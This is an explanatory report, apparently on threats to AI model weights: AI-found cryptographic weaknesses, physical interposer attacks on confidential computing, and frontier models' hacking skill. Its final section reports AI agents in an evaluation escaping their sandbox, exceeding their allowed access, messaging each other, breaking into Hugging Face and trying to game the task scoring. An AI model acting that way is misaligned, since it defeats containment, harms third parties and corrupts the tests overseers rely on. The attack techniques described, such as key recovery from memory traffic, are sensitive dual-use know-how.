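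Sources disagree about whether the discovery affects RSA. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed, and his warning covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the Financial Times reported that the discovery does not affect RSA (Wang, 2026, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin likewise takes the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring (SMBlog, 2026, *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*).

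Prince may just have been listing what people should replace, since a large quantum computer would break both methods. If so, the sources agree, but no one has officially stated that RSA is unaffected.

### The conjecture that security falls by a third

A more specific but speculative claim began to circulate in early December. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) describes a rumour that a new algorithm reduces the work of attacking an *n*-bit curve from 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> to 2<sup>*n*/3</sup> steps and does not affect RSA. If so, each curve would lose a third of its bits of security.

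| Curve | Key length in bits | Accepted security, *n*/2 | Conjectured security, *n*/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 and Curve25519 | 256 | about 128 bits | about 85 bits |
| P-384 | 384 | 192 bits | 128 bits |
| Ed448 | 448 | about 224 bits | about 149 bits |
| P-521 | 521 | about 260 bits | about 174 bits |

The work needed to break a 256-bit curve would fall by a factor of about seven trillion. A machine that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 18 months instead of ten trillion years. Cook estimates that the energy would cost around $100 million, though rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. Attacking P-384 would be as hard as people had thought attacking P-256 was.

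The conjecture fits the public evidence well. Its figure of 85 bits for P-256 falls within the range that Chrome's plans suggest. It would also explain why the NSA's 2015 recommendations required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. If the conjecture is true, P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA both provide 128 bits.

Wang suspects that the NSA has known about the weakness since 2015 and that AI has rediscovered it. But the NSA attributed its 2015 advice to progress in quantum computing, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. The good fit between the rumour and the advisory doesn't confirm Wang's suspicion either, because someone could have invented the rumour by working out from the advisory what formula would leave P-384 with 128 bits.

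Even a correct formula would leave out important details. int08h asks what an attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that requires many signatures from the same device threatens fewer systems than one that works on any public key. If the attack requires a huge table that is built once, breaking the first key would take a great deal of computation and breaking later ones much less.

### Published algorithms for elliptic curves

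Several public papers from the autumn added to the confusion. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the hardest cases of a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, take exponential time. Researchers in Bochum then built on this to design an algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that needs no quantum computer. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that its running time for a *b*-bit curve is 2<sup>*O*(*b*/(log *b*)<sup>1/4</sup>)</sup>. For large enough *b*, this is less than the 2<sup>*b*/2</sup> of Pollard's rho.

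The new algorithm may be faster than the old attack only for very long keys. The *O* in the formula stands for an unstated constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the algorithm would take about 2<sup>152</sup> steps for a 256-bit curve, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for the old attack, and would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits.

A related paper from Zhejiang University appeared on 24 November and led some people to announce that elliptic-curve signatures were broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Kanno worked through the paper's method for P-256, found that a single step would take far longer than Pollard's rho, and concluded that the paper gave no reason to change the curve's 128-bit rating. If AI has found a practical weakness in P-256, the attack probably uses something these papers do not contain.

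### A quantum attack too large to run

Anthropic's lattice papers concern the methods meant to replace elliptic curves. A lattice can be described by a large table of unrelated numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead use structured lattices, in which a few numbers generate the rest of the table by a fixed pattern. The pattern keeps keys small and computations fast, but it can help an attacker, as a symmetry did with HAWK.

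Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than in an exponential attack. This can matter in theory and make no difference in practice. In a made-up example, the old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and the new one takes 2 to the power of (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>3</sup>. At a size of 1,024, the attacks take 2<sup>1024</sup> and 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, both infeasible. At a size of about a million, they take 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> and 2<sup>8000</sup> steps.

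At the sizes NIST chose, Claude's attack is much slower than previously known attacks. Martin reports that the review group estimates it would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even at the lowest security level. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic" because they are faster than other algorithms only on problems too large for anyone to solve. The attack would also require a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

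The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the company told the press that there was no real-world risk, but also said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run.

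Valsorda draws the opposite conclusion, that the result should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because AI companies have evidently been trying to break them and this is the best attack they found. The review group is more cautious. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether it will ever become practical. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, at the highest security level each application can support, and wants NIST to standardise methods based on other mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

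### Factoring RSA-896

AI can also reduce the resources an attack needs without discovering new mathematics. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. That month, AI coding agents helped factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The gain came from better engineering. Each step now takes less computing time, but the number of steps still follows the same formula, so RSA's rating in bits stays the same.

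By the usual formula for the number field sieve, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, so 1,024-bit keys have little safety margin left. A 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Faster software can't make up a difference that large, but a mathematical advance like the one rumoured for elliptic curves could do so at once.

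### What depends on public keys

These discoveries affect the encrypted weights file least, because AES does not use public keys. Claude's work on AES produced only a small gain against a shortened version of the cipher. daily.dev's *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines* summarises Valsorda's view that 128-bit symmetric encryption remains safe even against quantum computers. But several protections around the file use public-key methods.

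| Protection | What the public-key method does | What an attacker could do after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between machines | Lets both ends agree on an AES key | Decrypt recorded traffic, including weights |
| Software approval | Signs each program | Pass off malicious software as the developer's |
| Firmware checks | Sign the basic software that starts a machine | Pass off altered firmware as genuine |
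| Attestation | Signs a report of what a chip is running | Pose as a genuine enclave and ask for the decryption key |
| Staff logins with security keys | Prove that the user holds the device | Impersonate an employee |
| Encrypted file on disk | Sometimes encrypts the file's AES key | Recover the AES key and decrypt the file |

The last row concerns key wrapping, in which a key management system encrypts the file's AES key with a second key. If the second key is also an AES key, the weaknesses don't matter. If it is an elliptic-curve key, a thief who has the file and the wrapped key can attack the curve instead of AES. Companies often store wrapped keys next to the files they unlock, because wrapping is supposed to make that safe. A company can fix this without encrypting terabytes of weights again. It only has to wrap the AES key with a stronger method and destroy every old copy of the wrapped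 key, though this does not help if a thief has already copied the file and the old wrapped key.

An attacker who recovered a developer's signing key could keep forging signatures until the developer noticed and told every machine to stop trusting the key. A forged attestation may only have to work once, although a well-designed keyserver would also check where the request came from. The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update, so some machines may keep using a weak method until they are retired.

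Attacking the hardware may still be cheaper than breaking a curve. Garrett estimates that extracting a private key from a common type of security chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If Cook's figure of $100 million is roughly right, an attacker with access to the chip would spend far less by attacking it directly. Breaking the curve would mainly help attackers who cannot get near the machine or who have only a recording of its traffic.

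### Recorded traffic

The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Replacing the encryption does not protect traffic they have recorded, because they can work on their copy for as long as necessary.

The two ends of a secure connection usually agree on a new key each time, which limits the damage because an attacker has to break connections one by one. At $100 million per connection, reading most people's traffic would not be worthwhile. Bellovin similarly points out that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, whereas almost nobody will care about an old shopping history.

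Weights are an unusually attractive target for such an attack. A company may send a complete model between data centres over a single connection, so an attacker who breaks one key could get the whole file. The attack's estimated cost of $100 million lies between the reported training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It is ten times the largest OC4 budget on RAND's scale but well within the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation. An OC4 operation could just afford the low end of Cook's range, while the high end would use up an entire OC5 budget.

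The attacker would also need to have tapped the right connection at the right time and stored terabytes of traffic. Even then, the model may be commercially obsolete by the time the attacker can decrypt it, though any dangerous abilities would remain.

### The move to post-quantum methods

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and critical systems should finish earlier. Most other deadlines are later. A 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Google has set a target of 2029, according to Otto. New purchases for national security systems must use post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027.

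Key agreement comes first because traffic recorded today can't be protected later. It is also the easier part, since the software already exists. About 70 percent of browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method, in which case an attacker must break both to read the traffic. If the older method is a 256-bit curve and the rumours are true, it is a weaker backup than its users intended, but ML-KEM still protects the connection.

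Signatures take longer to replace. A machine that accepts both old and new signatures remains vulnerable, because an attacker can forge an old one. Valsorda points out that a system becomes secure only once nothing in it trusts a vulnerable key. For AI companies, the vulnerable keys include those that approve software, identify machines and staff, and release the weights.

Moving to a larger curve would be a smaller change. P-384 would restore the expected 128 bits if the conjecture is correct. *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Cook, 2026) recommends considering Ed448, which is larger than P-384, faster, and easier to program safely. A large quantum computer could break either curve, using an algorithm the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994 that efficiently solves both factoring and discrete logarithms. *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography* (Khattar, Zalcman and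 colleagues, 2026) estimates that a network of at most 13 suitable quantum computers, prepared in advance, could recover a 256-bit private key in about 21 seconds. Such machines do not exist yet, but a company that switches to a larger curve now would have to migrate again before they do.

### The dispute over restricting research

The NSA is considering strict limits on the research that led to these discoveries. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December, the agency may require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. It may also demand to see significant findings first and limit what customers of commercial models can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

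The same story reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the research a "huge national security issue" and supports a strong role for the government. The NSA denied that it was slowing down technology and told the New York Times that it was working with the companies on defence and on research that improves national security.

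The best argument for restrictions is that replacing cryptography takes years, while an attacker can use a published method immediately. Even a delay of a few months would help if companies used it to migrate, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have migrated by mid-2027. A customer with a capable model might also find an attack and not intend to report it. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography.

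The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI endorse this argument in their joint statement, though they withhold their methods. They add that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving attempts to break them. The review group also welcomed such work by AI companies, if they disclose the results responsibly. If researchers had stopped looking for weaknesses earlier in 2026, HAWK might still be a candidate for standardisation, and the companies would have had no new reason to hurry their migration.

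How long a restriction would help depends on how soon others find the same weakness. Wang expects a Chinese model to find it within months or a year. That estimate is plausible if Anthropic and OpenAI really found the weakness independently within a few months of each other. American rules would also have little effect on open-weight models.

The United States has tried to control cryptography before. In the 1980s the NSA sought a committee to review academic papers before publication, and in the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. int08h recalls that one engineer could export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government eased these rules in 2000. The new controls would try to stop attacks on encryption rather than its spread, and temporary secrecy is more useful to defenders when it covers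 an attack.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. If it saw new attacks first, it could warn defenders, but it could also use the attacks before anyone else knew about them. Its public warning in December shows that it can choose defence, but outsiders can't tell how long it waited or what it has not disclosed. A fixed deadline for telling the affected companies would reduce this problem and give defenders time to migrate without stopping the research.

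## Physical attacks on the chips that hold weights in use

The secrecy of a running model's weights depends on confidential computing. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers defeated this protection with homemade circuit boards, the cheapest of which cost less than 50 euros. They exploited the way the processors use AES to encrypt memory, but did not break the cipher itself.

### A circuit board under the memory module

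Confidential computing on servers mostly uses one of three products. Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The server's operator controls the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines. All three products are designed to keep data secret even from a malicious hypervisor, so the researchers assumed an attacker who already controlled the server's software.

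They also added an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Everything the processor writes to the module or reads from it passes through the board. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one interferes with it.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Physical access | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Active board, under 50 euros | Limited access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
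| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 memory | Passive board and second-hand electronics | A memory slot, with the memory slowed down | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Passive board and second-hand electronics, under $1,000 | A memory slot, with the memory slowed down | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Active board, $159 in parts | One short visit | Forged TDX attestations, and other users' data in TDX's default mode |

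Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its board makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address of their own. KU Leuven describes it as a continuation of the team's 2024 BadRAM attack. Intel and AMD had responded to BadRAM with software fixes that look for duplicate addresses when the server starts. The new board gets past that check, as *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes in a survey of such attacks.

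WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. It took less than 45 minutes to extract an attestation key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Researchers at the same universities then extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the equipment with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring instruments. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Their board could monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, but an attacker who controls the operating system can move the target data to that channel.

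DDR5 uses a different command format, which makes Battering RAM's duplicate addresses impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a board that makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, so the old data stays in place. The board runs at the memory's full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes, and the attack then runs entirely in software.

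### The same input gives the same output

The attacks on recorded traffic work because the memory encryption is deterministic. The processor turns a block of data *P* at the physical address *a* into the encrypted block

*C* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*a*, *P*)

where *K* is a secret key. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same *C* both times. An observer without *K* can't decrypt *C* but can recognise it when it comes back. By arranging for known data to pass through an address, the observer can build a dictionary of encrypted blocks and their meanings.

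A dictionary is useful only if there are few possible entries, as in some digital signature software. To sign an attestation, the program picks a one-time secret number *t* and splits it into short chunks. It builds a table with one entry for each possible chunk value, then looks up each chunk in the table. With 4-bit chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number requires 64 lookups. Someone who can tell which encrypted entry the program reads at each lookup learns *t* chunk by chunk.

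The number *t* is as sensitive as the private key. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and anyone can compute the fingerprint *h* of the signed message. The private key *d* then follows from

*d* = (*st* − *h*)/*r*

with arithmetic that wraps around at the number of points on the curve. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by watching a single signature.

Model weights are much harder to look up in this way. A 16-byte block holds 32 weights at half a byte each, which allows 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, far too many for a dictionary. A thief would therefore go after a key that unlocks the weights. However, a timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights themselves by studying encrypted memory.

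DDRop exploits another omission. The processor does not check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose memory holds a user's permission to read a file, and the processor overwrites it with a refusal. If the board drops that write, the old permission remains and still decrypts correctly, because it was valid when the processor wrote it. On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that clear a new table of memory addresses, so the table kept entries they had prepared. This let their virtual machine reach any address in the server's memory.

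Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and checked for altered or outdated data. That design could protect at most 512 megabytes, about 1/3,000 the size of Kimi K3's weight file. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these guarantees on servers to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

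Faster memory does not solve the problem either. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap team suggested higher memory speeds as one defence because their equipment had to slow the memory down. A year later, DDRop worked without slowing the memory down.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

Unlike a stolen disk encryption key, which exposes only one disk, a stolen attestation key lets an attacker make false claims about any computer, and other people's systems will act on those claims. For example, a developer's keyserver would send the decryption key for the weights to an ordinary server with no protection.

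Chuang and colleagues took their keys from machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, so a keyserver that required the latest updates would have accepted the forgeries. The attacker also doesn't need to get near the machine that holds the weights, because they can buy a server of the same type, extract its key at home and use that key against someone else's keyserver. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it learns about the theft, but it might not find out, because nobody else would be monitoring the attacker's own server.

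AMD signs its attestations with the elliptic curve P-384, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to the product. Stronger cryptography would not stop an attacker who can read the private key out of memory.

DDRop can forge an attestation without stealing a key. When a virtual machine starts, TDX records a fingerprint of its software, and the processor later signs that fingerprint on request. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own machine and replaced its recorded fingerprint with a legitimate machine's, which the processor then signed. The forgery also works in Intel's stricter memory mode, which would stop the board from reading other users' machines.

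Chuang and colleagues also obtained the master key for all of Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, by attacking one computer. The network stored the same key in an enclave on every participating computer. A developer who encrypted every deployed copy of a model with the same key would run the same risk.

A client cannot tell from an attestation where a machine is, even if the attestation is genuine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that after a client has checked a genuine enclave, an attacker can silently redirect the connection and the client's data to a compromised machine. The team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the affected systems include the one Meta uses to process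 WhatsApp messages privately.

### Nvidia's AI chips depend on the processor beside them

Nvidia offers confidential computing on its recent graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI. None of the four interposer attacks broke into a GPU. But a GPU takes instructions from an ordinary processor, and Nvidia's protection builds on that processor's. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP or an equivalent from Arm as a requirement. The protected virtual machine on the processor encrypts data and puts it in shared memory, and the GPU then copies and decrypts it.

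*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who controls the virtual machine or can read its memory can therefore get the weights or the keys before the GPU's own protection applies.

Before sending secrets, a remote party normally asks for two signed reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running two applications without any protection, one of which was a front end for a language model.

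Intel and Nvidia now offer a service that checks both reports in one procedure for the H100 and the newer B200 (Intel, 2026). This makes the check easier to carry out correctly, but the processor's report still relies on a signing key that researchers have extracted from memory.

Sources disagree about what protects the weights once they reach the GPU. The GPU's memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the chip. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that weights are unencrypted there in both the H100's generation and the next one, Blackwell. Only access rules keep other programs out, because encrypting the memory would slow down every calculation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same for the H100 but says Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. The paper could not test this because no cloud company yet offered a Blackwell chip in confidential mode. A later paper, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing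 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), describes the weights as protected in GPU memory but does not attribute this to encryption.

The disagreement matters less because HBM is hard to tap. It has no slot for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections inside. That takes far more skill than soldering a board and might destroy an expensive chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. The processor's memory would be easier to tap, and the published attacks targeted it.

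### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but say they never promised that their products would stop them. Intel (2025) repeats its 2021 statement that its server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and does not stop a physical attacker from tampering with or replaying data. Intel therefore did not plan to register Battering RAM and WireTap as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the warning to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

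Intel offers partial help through a stricter memory mode, which adds protection against duplicate addresses, and through certificates that owners can use to show which machines they control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will eventually drop SGX in favour of TDX. The switch alone would not stop these attacks, since TEE.fail and DDRop both defeated TDX.

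The exclusion is reasonable for a developer who runs a model in a guarded data centre. Strangers can't reach the memory slots, and confidential computing still protects the weights against a remote intruder or an administrator who has only software access. *TEE Anchor* notes that such sites are harder to attack because the attacker has to install a board in the machine. The exclusion is odder if the developer rents the data centre, because the same company usually owns the building and operates the hypervisor. As *AMD SEV-SNP* observes, the customer then has to trust the company with physical access to the machine while distrusting its hypervisor.

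Guards don't eliminate the risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues list as possible attackers technicians, administrators and contractors with access to the racks, and people who could plant a board in a server in transit. Someone who needs only a few minutes at one machine is hard to catch unless the site has strict rules about working alone and inspecting equipment.

A guarded building also doesn't protect against the use of an attestation key that a thief has extracted elsewhere. The developer can counter this by giving the keyserver a list of the individual processors in the building. A forged report carries the identity of the processor the key came from, so the keyserver would reject a report forged with a key from the attacker's own server. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and some blockchain projects are introducing them. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related measure, in which both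 the chip maker and another organisation vouch for a machine.

When a customer or a foreign company hosts the weights on its own hardware, the chip makers' reply doesn't reassure the developer, because the host can open a server whenever it likes. A list of approved processors doesn't protect the weights either, because the host could attack a machine that is on the list and exactly where the developer expects it to be.

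A government could also order an honest host to give it access, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list this as one way to install a board. The developer would probably not find out, since DDRop lets an attacker restore the original data and leave the victim's attestation unchanged. A contract or the threat of losing business may still deter a commercial customer, but will do little to deter a state that wants the model.

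The equipment also costs very little compared with what a host could gain from the weights. RAND's low scores for penetrating secured hardware were for an outsider attacking a company, so they don't apply to a host that has its own servers and plenty of time.

### Attacks that need no one at the machine

Some attacks published in 2026 require no interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on SEV-SNP by a malicious hypervisor. As an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up the table that records which virtual machine owns which part of memory. The attack redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The setup appears to succeed, but the real table has not been set up. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge attestations.

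*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates an attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The attack runs custom code on the chip's security processor and reads out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The chip has a different key for each firmware version, but anyone with the seed can compute them all and make a machine with old, vulnerable firmware appear to have the newest version.

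The side-channel attack *SKYFALL* lets privileged software recover fragments of data a confidential virtual machine left in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

These attacks weaken the makers' reply, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a malicious hypervisor. They could also let a remote intruder who takes over a cloud company's hypervisor attack without entering the building. In the long run they may be easier to deal with than interposers, because on machines already in use, makers can often fix the firmware but not the memory encryption engine.

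### What a frontier model could add

Specialists used machine learning to analyse side channels long before today's large language models. For example, a trained program can find a faint pattern in thousands of noisy measurements of a chip's power use. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a recent toolkit that records side channels on ordinary SEV-SNP servers and uses statistics and machine learning to estimate how much information leaks. The toolkit's developers found that a malicious hypervisor could still exploit these leaks. AMD classed all the techniques as known and out of scope, and pointed to new protections in its Zen 5 processors.

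SNPeek automates one part of the analysis, but it does not test whether a model such as Claude can plan and carry out a hardware attack. Claude's attack on HAWK does not show this either, because it started from an exact mathematical description and involved no physical measurements. The judgements in the following table are based on the work that the interposer attacks required, not on evaluation scores, so they are much less certain than the results on cryptography.

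| Part of the attack | What it requires | What a model could plausibly supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness in the design | Knowledge of processors and cryptography | Most of the analysis |
| Finding out which data goes to which memory module | Experiments on a real server | The plan and the interpretation |
| Taking control of the server's software | Low-level programming | Most of the code |
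| Recovering a key from recordings | Mathematics and programming | Most of the analysis |
| Designing the board | Electronics | A draft, which someone has to build and test |
| Building the board | Parts, tools and steady hands | Instructions and help with faults |
| Installing it | Access to the machine | Nothing directly |

Other hardware attacks also combine analysis that a model could help with and physical work that a person has to do. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip, often by briefly changing its voltage, so that it skips a security check. A model could choose which voltages and moments to try and learn from the results, but a person has to connect the equipment and replace any chips it destroys. To reverse engineer a chip, people remove its layers one at a time and photograph them under a microscope. Turning the photographs into a circuit diagram is slow work that a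 model might speed up considerably. Interposers require less from an attacker than fault injection does, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, so a model would have less expertise to replace.

De Meulemeester and colleagues released DDRop's board designs, controller software and attack code, so someone who wants to repeat the attack on the same type of server needs less help from a model. A model would help more with adapting the attack to different hardware, or with working out why a home-made board doesn't work. AI agents did comparable work on software when they adapted existing factoring programs to factor RSA-896, but a faulty solder joint gives a model much less information than a program's error message does.

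AI help would most benefit people who have the machines but not the expertise. A medium-sized company that hosts a developer's model may have technicians who can open a server and solder, but nobody who understands memory encryption. An AI assistant could tell the technicians what to build and interpret their measurements. The most capable states already employ specialists in memory encryption, so AI would mainly save them time. A criminal group outside a guarded data centre would gain little, because it still could not reach the memory slots.

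A group that cannot reach the hardware itself could try to recruit an insider who can. DDRop's short installation makes this more worrying, because the insider would only have to insert a board that somebody else had built and then leave, without needing to understand the attack. A model could prepare the technical side, but the group would still have to find the insider, win them over and supply the equipment. Robots that replace parts in a data centre could eventually provide another way in, because whoever controlled their software could use them to handle the hardware.

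A model would need the least human help with software attacks such as Mior and SKYFALL. Finding them requires studying manuals and firmware and running many experiments on a processor. A model with privileged access to a server could do all of this through a keyboard interface. Whether it could find such a flaw by itself depends on how well its skill with ordinary software carries over to poorly documented hardware.

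Chip makers can give the same work to a model before they release a processor, with the advantage of having the full design. They could find firmware flaws early and correct them on existing machines. A flaw in the memory encryption engine would take longer to fix, because the maker has to build any solution into a new chip and wait for data centres to replace the old ones.

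## Frontier models against software defences

An old maxim in computer security, usually credited to RSA co-inventor Adi Shamir, is that attackers bypass cryptography instead of breaking it. That has held so far, even though frontier models have now found weaknesses in the mathematics too. Claude's attack on shortened AES needs more data than anyone could send, and nobody is known to have used the reported weakness in elliptic curves. During the same months, models found thousands of faults in ordinary software, and a group of AI agents used such faults to break into a real company.

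### From a fault to a working attack

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software faults, including at least one in every major operating system and every major browser. Others were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. According to daily.dev, these included libraries for TLS, which secures web connections, SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, and AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting data with AES. A company that encrypts its weights with AES relies on such code.

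An attacker who finds a software fault still has to work out how to exploit it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to do this concerned them most in Anthropic's internal tests. The model could turn individual faults into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

The benchmark ExploitGym measures the same skill. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. By July, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the tasks at least once over many attempts. None had solved the other 198, some of which may be impossible. That total overstates what one model can do in one attempt. Each task is also much narrower than stealing weights, which requires an attacker to get through a whole network.

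Evaluators imitate that situation with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. OpenAI (2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain complex operations over long periods. Success on a range may not carry over to a network with security staff and automated alarms. Hugging Face had both when OpenAI's models broke in, so the incident is in some ways a harder test than a range, but one uncontrolled case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

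### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. To measure the models' full hacking ability, it had switched off the safeguards used in its products. Many copies of the models worked as separate agents, each on its own task, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They could still reach an internal service for installing software packages.

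OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents exploited previously unknown faults in this service to reach the internet, and also used the service to leave each other messages. Online, they found 14 working Hugging Face logins that had become public, and used these and more unknown faults to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data and internal credentials. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

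OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records, and they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They could already produce the flags without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to get the automated scoring to accept them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the scoring did not check how an agent had obtained a flag. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

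Most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Fortune (2026). Human attackers might have given up, but agents can easily keep trying. A Hugging Face employee noted that the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, whereas a criminal who wanted to do damage would run the commands for real.

None of the steps OpenAI describes involved breaking a cipher or signature scheme. In June, the package service issued a valid administrator credential in response to a request with an invalid signature. In July, the agents obtained the service's signing key and made administrator credentials themselves.

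In less than three weeks, the agents exploited at least five faults that the software's makers had not known about. RAND had estimated only a 20 to 40 percent chance that a criminal syndicate with a million dollars would get access to such faults at scale.

### Whether any weights were at risk

Hugging Face hosts many models that anyone can download, so tampering was a greater danger there than theft. An intruder who altered a popular model could affect everyone who later downloaded it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders altered public models or datasets.

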